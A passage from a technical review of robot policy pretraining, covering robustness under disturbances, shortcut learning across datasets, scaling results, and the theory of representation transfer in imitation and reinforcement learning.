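Policies with similar success rates on the normal tasks could differ a good deal under disturbance. AVA-VLA's success rate fell from 95% in normal conditions to 49.67% with disturbances, while CogACT's fell from 94% to 58.33%. The table shows the share of its normal success rate that a policy kept under five of the most damaging disturbances.

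| Disturbance | Average of seven policies | Worst policy | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the image covered | 32.7% | 22.8% | 44.2% |
| Errors in the reported gripper pose | 39.1% | 29.3% | 50.7% |
| Motion blur | 45.9% | 2.3% | 68.6% |
| Delayed actions | 47.7% | 42.3% | 58.8% |
| Distracting clauses in the instruction | 48.5% | 0.4% | 71.7% |

Policies kept on average 54.0% of their success with errors in the robot's readings of its own position, 55.4% with visual faults, 56.4% with language changes and 60.8% with faults in carrying out actions. They kept 73.8% when the scene contained extra objects or when objects had a different mass and friction. Changing the physics of objects is milder than Zhao's heavier walker, because the robot's own body stays the same.

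Delay hurt every policy, and at the longest delay of five steps they kept only 16% to 45% of their success. Other faults affected some policies far more than others. Under the strongest blur, π0.5 kept 0.5% of its success, while TBD-VLA kept about 68%. A single distracting clause in the instruction stopped OpenVLA-OFT almost completely. This complicates Fei and colleagues' finding that the policy ignores language, because an instruction can evidently disrupt its behaviour even when the policy makes little use of the meaning.

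The size of the losses should be treated with some caution. TBD-VLA lost about a third of its success under the mildest blur and only slightly more under the strongest. Five of the policies showed a similarly flat pattern with distracting clauses. Something common to all the disturbed trials, other than the disturbance itself, may be lowering success. Chen and colleagues do not test this, so the comparisons between disturbances are more reliable than the total loss.

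None of the three benchmarks compares the same policy with and without robot pretraining, so their results are compatible with the TRI team's. A pretrained policy can be much more robust than one without pretraining and still fail often. The tested policies had also been fine-tuned on a narrow set of LIBERO scenes, which may have overwritten some of what they learned in pretraining.

### Reading the task from the background

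Training on a large dataset can itself make a policy ignore instructions. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined 27 of the smaller datasets that make up Open X-Embodiment. Each came from its own robots and rooms, so images within a dataset looked much alike, while those from different datasets hardly overlapped. In a simulator, three policies trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one dataset, but went to pick up a Coke can, a task from another.

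*Shortcut learning* means relying on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. Suppose the instruction is always "pick up the cup" in data from a kitchen and always "pick up the pen" in data from a laboratory. A policy can choose the correct object every time by looking only at the room. If someone in the kitchen then asks for the pen, a policy that learned this shortcut reaches for the cup.

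Xing and colleagues measure how closely the task u and the irrelevant feature v are linked with

link = 2 I(u; v) / (H(u) + H(v))

where I is mutual information and H is uncertainty. In the example, there are two equally likely instructions and two equally likely rooms, so each has an uncertainty of one bit. The room reveals the instruction completely, so the mutual information is also one bit. The link is 2 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1, its maximum.

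Variety within each dataset weakens the link. If each dataset had four objects and four backgrounds of its own, in every combination, there would be eight objects and eight backgrounds in all. Both uncertainties would be three bits, but a background would still reveal only which dataset it came from, which is one bit. The link would fall to 2 / 6 = ⅓. In general, for two equally large datasets with nothing in common,

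link = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the uncertainties of u and v within each dataset, here 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8.

Overlap between the datasets also helps. If each dataset again has one background, but half the recordings in each room show the robot picking up a sponge, the uncertainty about the instruction is 1.5 bits. Knowing the room removes 0.5 bits, so the link is 2 × 0.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 0.4. Each room goes with two instructions, so the policy has to use the instruction to determine which task to do.

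#### Testing the remedy

Xing and colleagues tried this on a real robot arm with two cameras in different places. They fine-tuned π0 on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera, object and instruction, then swapped the pairings in the test.

| Training data | Tendency to follow the camera instead of the instruction (0 to 1) | Success with swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate datasets | 0.6 | 20% |
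| With a third object, recorded from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With generated images from the other camera's position | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object bridged the datasets, like the sponge in the example, so neither of the original objects had to appear in front of both cameras. The new recordings also gave the policy more data, which may account for part of the improvement. Generated images were less effective but required no new demonstrations. The baseline result shows that π0's large-scale pretraining did not prevent it from learning a new shortcut during fine-tuning.

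More varied training data can make the problem worse if the new conditions are tied to particular tasks. In a simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position. Success with unfamiliar pairings of task and position fell to zero. By their formula, the link between task and camera position is 0.46 when five tasks share each position, and it rises back to 1 when each position has only one task.

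The formula measures the opportunity for a shortcut, not whether a policy will use it. Xing and colleagues have not identified which shortcuts policies learn from the full Open X-Embodiment dataset. But their account plausibly explains why some LIBERO policies ignore instructions. If a scene nearly always comes with the same task during training, the instruction adds little information.

### Does more pretraining close the gap?

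The clearest recent evidence on scale comes from *SWAM* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, November 2026). Their *world action model* starts from a network pretrained to generate video and predicts upcoming video and robot actions together. They assembled about 47,000 hours of recordings: 11,000 of general video, 11,000 of first-person video, 15,000 of people using handheld grippers, and 10,000 of robots.

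After pretraining, they fine-tuned the model on 50 simulated two-armed tasks from RoboTwin, with 50 demonstrations each, all recorded in tidy scenes. The easy test also used tidy scenes. The hard test varied the background, clutter, lighting, table height and camera position all at once. In this experiment, the first stage of pretraining used only the recordings of people, and robot data came last.

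| Pretraining before fine-tuning | Easy | New background | New lighting | Clutter | New table height | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video generation only | 76.16% | 59.12% | 76.24% | 51.28% | 57.68% | 34.56% |
| Plus 20,000 steps on human recordings | 82.64% | 72.16% | 84.08% | 68.56% | 70.32% | 53.84% |
| Plus 75,000 steps on human recordings | 85.68% | 77.92% | 85.60% | 78.48% | 75.44% | 59.60% |
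| The same, then 25,000 steps on robot data | 88.08% | 82.16% | 88.08% | 80.72% | 76.96% | 61.52% |

Pretraining on human recordings raised success on the hard test from 34.56% to 59.60%, a much larger gain than on the easy one. But 19 of those 25 percentage points came from the first 20,000 steps. The longer run went through the same set of roughly 26,000 hours of video more than twice, processing the equivalent of about 67,500 hours. The experiment therefore shows the effect of longer pretraining, but not how much greater variety in the data would help.

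The content of the recordings also mattered. In a separate comparison, removing the action labels from the handheld-gripper videos but keeping every video lowered success on the hard test from 51.28% to 46.72%. Most of the benefit over video generation alone therefore remained without any recorded actions. In another test, describing each movement and its surroundings in more detail raised the score from 47.20% to 55.04%. One sample of robot data had only 592 different instructions for 145,430 recordings, and rewording these instructions in many ways raised the score from 50.80% to 54.76%.

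Adding a robust encoder to a larger policy does not necessarily make the policy more robust. Adding features from DINOv2, the encoder that had done well in changed houses, lowered success on the hard test from 49.52% to 39.76%. Zhou, Xia and colleagues suggest that the new connections, which had not had the same large-scale video pretraining, made the policy depend more on the appearance of its training scenes.

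They also tested whether longer pretraining helped a real two-armed robot stack cups, fold a towel and put a gift in a box. With unfamiliar objects or backgrounds, its success rate rose from 33.33% after 22,500 hours of training video to 48.89% after 90,000 hours, so it still failed about half the time. Without this pretraining, it never completed a task. In the main comparison with other policies, a model pretrained on the full mixture, including robot data, succeeded 40.00% of the time in these unfamiliar conditions, compared with 23.33% for the best competitor and 20.00% for π0.5. Each average covers 90 trials, so the difference between 48.89% and 40.00% could be due to chance.

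## When does theory guarantee transfer, and when does it rule it out?

Theorems guarantee transfer when a new task needs only features that the encoder had to learn for earlier tasks, and the pretraining data cover the situations that arise in the new task. Nearly all of these theorems concern a frozen encoder with a single linear layer trained on top. Theorems that rule out transfer describe worst cases. In some, the agent still faces an impractically long search even though its encoder looks good. In others, no compact encoder trained on video without recorded actions can work.

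### Which new tasks do the old ones cover?

Suppose an encoder outputs three features, and the right action in every task is a weighted sum of them. One pretraining task (a *source task*) has weights (1, 0, 0) and another has (0, 1, 0). A new task (the *target task*) with weights (1, 1, 0) uses only the first two features, which the encoder had to get right for pretraining to succeed. A target task with weights (0, 0, 1) uses only the third feature. Neither source task used that feature, so the encoder could output anything for it without raising the pretraining loss.

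A target task lies in the *linear span* of the source tasks if its weight vector is a weighted sum of theirs. If the sources are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the span includes (1, 1, 0), which is their sum, but not (0, 0, 1).

In practice, being in the span is a matter of degree. If the second source task had the weights (1, 0.01, 0), the span would be the same, because (0, 1, 0) = 100 × (1, 0.01, 0) − 100 × (1, 0, 0). But this sum multiplies any error in the source tasks by 100. Theorists therefore work with *task diversity*, which measures how tightly good performance on the source tasks limits the error on the target task.

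### Imitation with a shared encoder

The simplest guarantee concerns systems that follow linear equations. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Imitation Learning for Linear Dynamical Systems*, study several experts who control the same system,

x′ = Ax + Bu + noise

where x is the state and u the action. Each expert chooses u = FΦx, plus some noise. The matrix Φ turns the state into a few features and is the same for every expert, while the weights F are specific to the task. Pretraining estimates Φ from many experts, so the target demonstrations only have to determine F. With n state measurements, k features and m motors, the result is

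squared tracking error ≲ kn / (source examples) + km / (target examples)

Tracking error is the distance between the states the learned controller reaches and those the expert reaches. The sign ≲ omits logarithms and constants, which depend on how stable the system is and how well the source tasks cover the target's states.

In the simulation, the controller receives 50 measurements and drives two motors, and four features are enough. Learning the controller directly means fitting 2 × 50 = 100 weights to the target demonstrations, while a pretrained Φ leaves only 2 × 4 = 8 weights to fit. Pretraining on nine source controllers reduced the tracking error and made the learned controller stable more often, especially when target data were scarce.

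The guarantee covers the states that the learned controller reaches, so it accounts for compounding errors. This doesn't conflict with the exponential growth of errors that Simchowitz and colleagues proved possible, because here the system is linear and random disturbances spread the demonstrations in every direction. The theorem also requires the matrices A and B to stay the same, so it covers a new task on the same system but not a change in the system's dynamics.

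Chan, Pereida and Bergstra (2023), in *A Statistical Guarantee for Representation Transfer in Multitask Imitation Learning*, allow nonlinear dynamics that differ between tasks, as long as all tasks share the same finite sets of states and actions. They limit the reward that a cloned policy loses relative to the expert:

loss ≤ 2√2 / (1−γ)² · √(ε + 2ζ)

The error ε shrinks with more source tasks, more demonstrations per source task and more target demonstrations. Source data reduce it faster when the source tasks are more diverse. The constant ζ accounts for experts that the policy network cannot represent exactly.

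This limit is very loose. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, but the factor multiplying the square root is about 28,000. The limit therefore falls below 100 only if ε + 2ζ is below about 0.0000125. The formula shows what transfer depends on, but a developer could not use it to decide how many demonstrations to record.

In simulated tests by Chan and colleagues, more source tasks and more source data generally helped. With the same target data, pretrained policies beat plain cloning on the cheetah and the walker, and performed about as well as it did on two simpler tasks. Chan and colleagues note that they have no practical way to measure diversity before training.

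#### Why the gain levels off

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning*, provide the most informative formula for neural-network encoders. With T source tasks, N examples of each and N′ examples of the target, it is roughly

error ≲ noise · [ mk/N′ + D · (mk/N + C/(NT)) ]

C measures how complicated the encoder may be. It is divided by NT because data from all the source tasks contributes to learning the encoder. D penalises poor coverage and is the product of two factors.

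One factor compares the tasks' weights. For target weights (0, 1, 0), it is 2 when the source weights are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and 40,000 when they are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.01, 0). The other factor compares the tasks' inputs. It is 1 if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, and grows as the source data cover the target's inputs less well. If the inputs don't overlap at all, success on the source tasks is no evidence about the target task, even when the weights are identical.

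Increasing the number of target demonstrations, N′, shrinks only the first term, mk/N′. The rest comes from flaws in the frozen encoder, and part of it, mk/N, remains even with unlimited source tasks, because N is the number of demonstrations per source task. The formula therefore implies that pretrained policies stop improving roughly when the target task has more demonstrations than each source task had.

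A cart-pole experiment showed this pattern. Policies were trained to balance the pole from camera images, in tasks that differed in the masses of the cart and pole and the pole's length. Each source task had ten demonstrations. Pretraining helped when the target task had few demonstrations, but the pretrained policies' performance levelled off soon after the target had more than ten. The setup suited the theorem unusually well because all the experts used the same image-processing network to locate the cart and pole and differed only in linear parts.

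The same reasoning may explain why most frozen encoders lost to plain cloning in Ortiz and colleagues' main test, where target data were plentiful.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a way to estimate diversity for a particular encoder. Their method fits the best linear layer to each task, then divides the average error on the source tasks by the error on the target. This partly meets the need that Chan and colleagues identified, but it requires a trained encoder and data from the target task. The proof that the estimate converges also assumes noiseless data.

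### Learning the new task from rewards

Imitation is the easier case because demonstrations show the agent what to do. An agent that learns from rewards has to find good actions itself, using features that may be slightly wrong.

Lu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process*, analyse this for one-step choices, where an action brings a reward but does not affect the next situation. They limit the *regret*, which is the total reward lost by not always choosing the best action. After T steps of pretraining on M tasks and t steps on the new one,

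regret ≲ t · √( Md(Mk + C) / (κT) ) + k√t

Here d measures how much data it takes to identify a reward function, and κ measures how well the pretraining data cover the new task's situations. The first term is the loss from a flawed encoder, which the agent incurs at every step that it uses the encoder. Pretraining for four times as long halves this loss. The last term is the loss from learning the new weights. It grows more slowly than t, so its average per step falls towards zero.

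Lu and colleagues derive three conditions for useful transfer:

- The source tasks cover the skills the new task needs. Its weights have to lie in their span, without the huge multipliers of the (1, 0.01, 0) example.
- The pretraining data cover the situations that the new task presents. If κ is close to zero, the guarantee is worthless.
- Pretraining lasts long enough to make the per-step cost small.

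They tested this with tasks in which an agent chooses among images of handwritten digits, each digit with its own hidden reward. On new tasks with reassigned rewards, regret levelled off sooner after pretraining on more tasks or for longer. In a small maze, learning on new tasks did not visibly converge with an encoder pretrained on a single task, while encoders pretrained on five or ten tasks did much better.

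Adding tasks helps by making it more likely that the new task lies in the span. The formula does not show this benefit, because its first term grows with M. The transfer theorem covers only one-step choices. The researchers expect it to extend to multi-step tasks but have not written out the proof.

#### When the dynamics differ between tasks

Agarwal, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Benefits of Representational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, do treat tasks with many steps, and let the dynamics vary. They assume that the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a has the form

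P(s′ | s, a) = μ(s′) · φ(s, a)

All tasks share the features φ, but each has its own μ. The span condition applies to μ at each next state separately. This means that if taking an action in some state of the target task can lead to s′, taking the same action in the same state must also be able to lead to s′ in at least one source task, though different source tasks can cover different parts of the target.

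The theorem needs two more conditions. Every source task must have some policy that reaches situations exercising all the features, and the researchers must have a simulator they can set to any state. Under these conditions, learning the target task is about as hard as if the agent knew the true features from the start, up to a factor that depends on how similar the tasks are. That factor is 1 when the target's dynamics are a fixed mixture of the sources' dynamics, and can be large when the target often produces observations that were rare in the sources.

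A small example shows the reason for the simulator condition. Two houses have the same floor plan, but one has red walls and the other blue. An encoder could label the red kitchen 1 and the red hall 2, but the blue kitchen 2 and the blue hall 1. Each labelling describes its own house perfectly, so the inconsistency between them does not raise the pretraining loss. In a new house with walls of both colours, label 1 can mean either room, and a policy that receives only the labels cannot tell which.

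Agarwal and colleagues prove that every pretraining method limited to ordinary play in the source tasks can fail this way. For each such method, there is a set of tasks where, with probability at least one half, every policy built on the features falls at least 0.5 short of the best return. Their method avoids this by taking a state from one house and simulating the next step in the other. These moves between red and blue rooms force the labels to agree.

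They tested the method on a *combination lock*, a task in which the agent must choose correctly at every step of a long sequence to earn the full reward. The table shows how many episodes of the target task each approach needed, averaged over five seeds.

| Source of the features | All tasks draw on the same images | Each source task has its own images |
|---|---|---|
| One source task | never solved | never solved |
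| Several source tasks, ordinary play | 8,006 | never solved |
| Several source tasks, simulator set to chosen states | 7,790 | 7,764 |
| True features supplied | 7,048 | 7,336 |
| No pretraining | 181,450 | 85,000 |

("Never solved" means not within the experiment's limit.)

With the right kind of access, pretraining was nearly as good as having the true features. The saving over no pretraining is imprecise in the first column because the runs without pretraining varied enormously. Features from a single source task failed because they can give the same label to two states that behave alike in that task but must be distinguished in another.

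Ordinary play is enough if every source task can produce every possible observation, as in the first column. Agarwal and colleagues consider this condition too strong for most practical problems. Robots in different laboratories don't meet it, and Xing and colleagues found that images from different robot datasets hardly overlap.

### Accurate features that contain no clues

The guarantees above assume a limit on how wrong the features are. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) shows what can happen when features are good but slightly wrong.

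In a tree of choices, an agent starts at the root and goes left or right at each level until it reaches the last. Exactly one of the final positions gives a reward. With 30 levels, including the root, there are about 537 million final positions, and without further information the agent can only try them one by one.

Each position is then given a feature vector of length 1, chosen so that any two are almost perpendicular. The dot product of a vector with itself is therefore 1, and its dot product with any other is close to 0. If the agent used the rewarding position's vector as its weights, a weighted sum of the features would predict the reward almost perfectly everywhere. This is an excellent representation by the usual standard. But the agent doesn't know which weights to use until it has found the reward, and the features don't help it search.

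The proof applies when the prediction error is at least about √(H/d), for H levels and d features. The number of attempts needed can then grow exponentially with H, even if the agent knows the whole tree except where the reward is. A single demonstration would reveal the path, so Du and colleagues prove an exponential gap between learning from rewards and imitating an expert. They also show that the search can remain exponential when the features express the best policy exactly, because features that make the right action easy to describe may not help the agent find it.

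#### Van Roy and Dong's reply

Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, accept the theorem but argue that its features are good only in a misleading sense. Anyone could choose the feature vectors at random without knowing where the reward is, and they would allow equally accurate predictions for a reward in any position. This works only because there are so many vectors.

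The reply quantifies this for one-step problems, where ε is the prediction error, d is the number of features and K is the number of actions. Features that carry no information can achieve error ε when ε√d is at least √(8 ln K). For a million actions and an error of 0.1, this requires about 11,000 features. If ε√d is at most 0.01, the agent can efficiently find an action whose reward is within ¼ of the best. With 100 features and an error of 0.001, it needs at most about 2,800 trials, however many actions there are. Neither result covers values of ε√d between these two thresholds.

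The reply is convincing about how to read the theorem. A small error is evidence of useful features only if it is small relative to the number of features, since a few features cannot fit well by accident. The reply is less reassuring about actual encoders, which are large. With 512 features, as in the comparison by Jajoo and colleagues, the efficient case would require an error of about 0.0004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both papers also leave out the rewards or other signs of progress that most practical tasks give before the goal, which real agents depend on.

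### Video without recorded actions

Most video doesn't record the actions that produced it. In *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) ask when this matters. Their encoder assigns each image one of a limited number of codes. They then freeze the encoder and give only the codes to the agent that learns the new task.

The positive result covers scenes in which nothing irrelevant moves predictably. Visual noise is allowed if it changes independently from frame to frame. In such scenes, two methods recover the true states from a reasonable amount of video: *forward modelling*, which predicts a later frame, and *temporal contrastive learning*, which decides whether one frame really follows another. The agent then needs no more practice of its own than if it had started with the true states.

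This guarantee, too, holds only if certain conditions are met. The videos must show every state that matters, the people or agents in them must not react to the noise, and any two states must lead to different futures. The gripper in Rakelly and colleagues' version of catcher breaks the last condition.

The negative result concerns scenes with irrelevant motion that persists over time, such as people walking past. Misra and colleagues describe an image containing a grid of identical mazes, each with something moving through it, where the agent controls only one. If the recordings include actions, a learner can find the maze whose movements match them and ignore the rest. Without actions, it can't tell which maze the agent controls. To be sure of keeping the agent's position, an encoder has to record the position in every maze. With nine mazes of ten positions each, that takes a billion codes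 instead of ten.

In the worst case, the encoder needs more than 16 million codes to come within 0.01 of the best return, and more than 500 trillion to come within 0.005. More video doesn't help, nor does more practice with the frozen codes. If actions are recorded, the same problems take only a moderate amount of data.

The theorem limits the number of codes, not the number of features. A vector of nine numbers, one for each maze, has a billion possible values, so the theorem does not rule it out. Most encoders for robots output hundreds of numbers and have room to encode irrelevant motion. The more likely problems for these encoders are that the policy has to learn which numbers to ignore and that training may favour the wrong ones.

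#### Moving diamonds

Misra and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world and two first-person shooting games by drawing ten coloured diamonds over each image. They froze each encoder and trained an agent on its output. For comparison, they included ACRO, a multi-step inverse dynamics method that uses recorded actions.

Without diamonds, both forward modelling and temporal contrastive learning produced successful agents. In the grid world, diamonds that jumped to random places in each frame did little harm to forward modelling or ACRO. Diamonds that moved along predictable paths made the contrastive encoder fail completely. It could match frames that belonged together from the diamonds alone, and images reconstructed from its features showed the diamonds but not the agent. Forward modelling still worked, though much less well in the grid world, and it deteriorated quickly as the noise increased,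 while ACRO continued to do well.

The gap in these results is in the direction the theory predicts, but its size depends heavily on the scene. Missing actions did little harm in Zhao, Karamcheti and colleagues' robot videos or in *SWAM*'s gripper recordings, probably because the robot or gripper accounted for most of the movement in the image. Misra and colleagues anticipate this exception. An encoder with limited capacity should tend to keep the agent's state if that state predicts the next frame better than anything else in the scene does.

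### Where real encoders depart from the theorems

The experiments in earlier sections break nearly every condition that the positive theorems rely on.

| Condition in the theorems | Experiments that break it |
|---|---|
| The encoder stays frozen under a linear layer | SMART and most vision-language-action models, which adjust more of the network |
| Pretraining finds the best solution for its loss | all large neural networks, whose training offers no such assurance |
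| Pretraining uses several control tasks | DINOv2 and CLIP, which learn from photographs |
| All tasks share their states and actions | transfer from the walker to the pendulum, or between robots |
| Pretraining data cover the new task's inputs | unfamiliar cameras, tabletops and objects |
| The agent can learn from the new task before the test | the heavier walker, and scenes changed after deployment |

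Transfer can still succeed when a theorem's conditions are broken, but it is no longer guaranteed. Premier-TACO gained 37 points over training from scratch on new bodies, a case none of these theorems covers. The negative theorems prove only that a method fails on at least one problem, which may be nothing like a particular robot's task.

The theorems are most useful for predicting the direction of an effect. They imply that pretraining helps most when target data are scarce, as it did for Cowling's robot arm and in the TRI team's breakfast task. They also imply that new source tasks help only if they add something the target task needs. This fits Korniak and colleagues' finding that training with more objects improved results on new objects, while training in more scenes barely helped.

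These bounds are of little use for predicting how much pretraining will help. Nobody has measured the span, κ or D for a large robot dataset, and for an encoder trained on photographs it isn't clear what the source tasks would be. The bounds also can't predict negative transfer, because they limit the error with pretraining but don't show how well the same network would have done without it.

The largest gap in the theory concerns changes after deployment. All the theorems that guarantee transfer let the agent learn from the target task, even if only to fit one linear layer, so none of them covers a robot whose camera moves during use.
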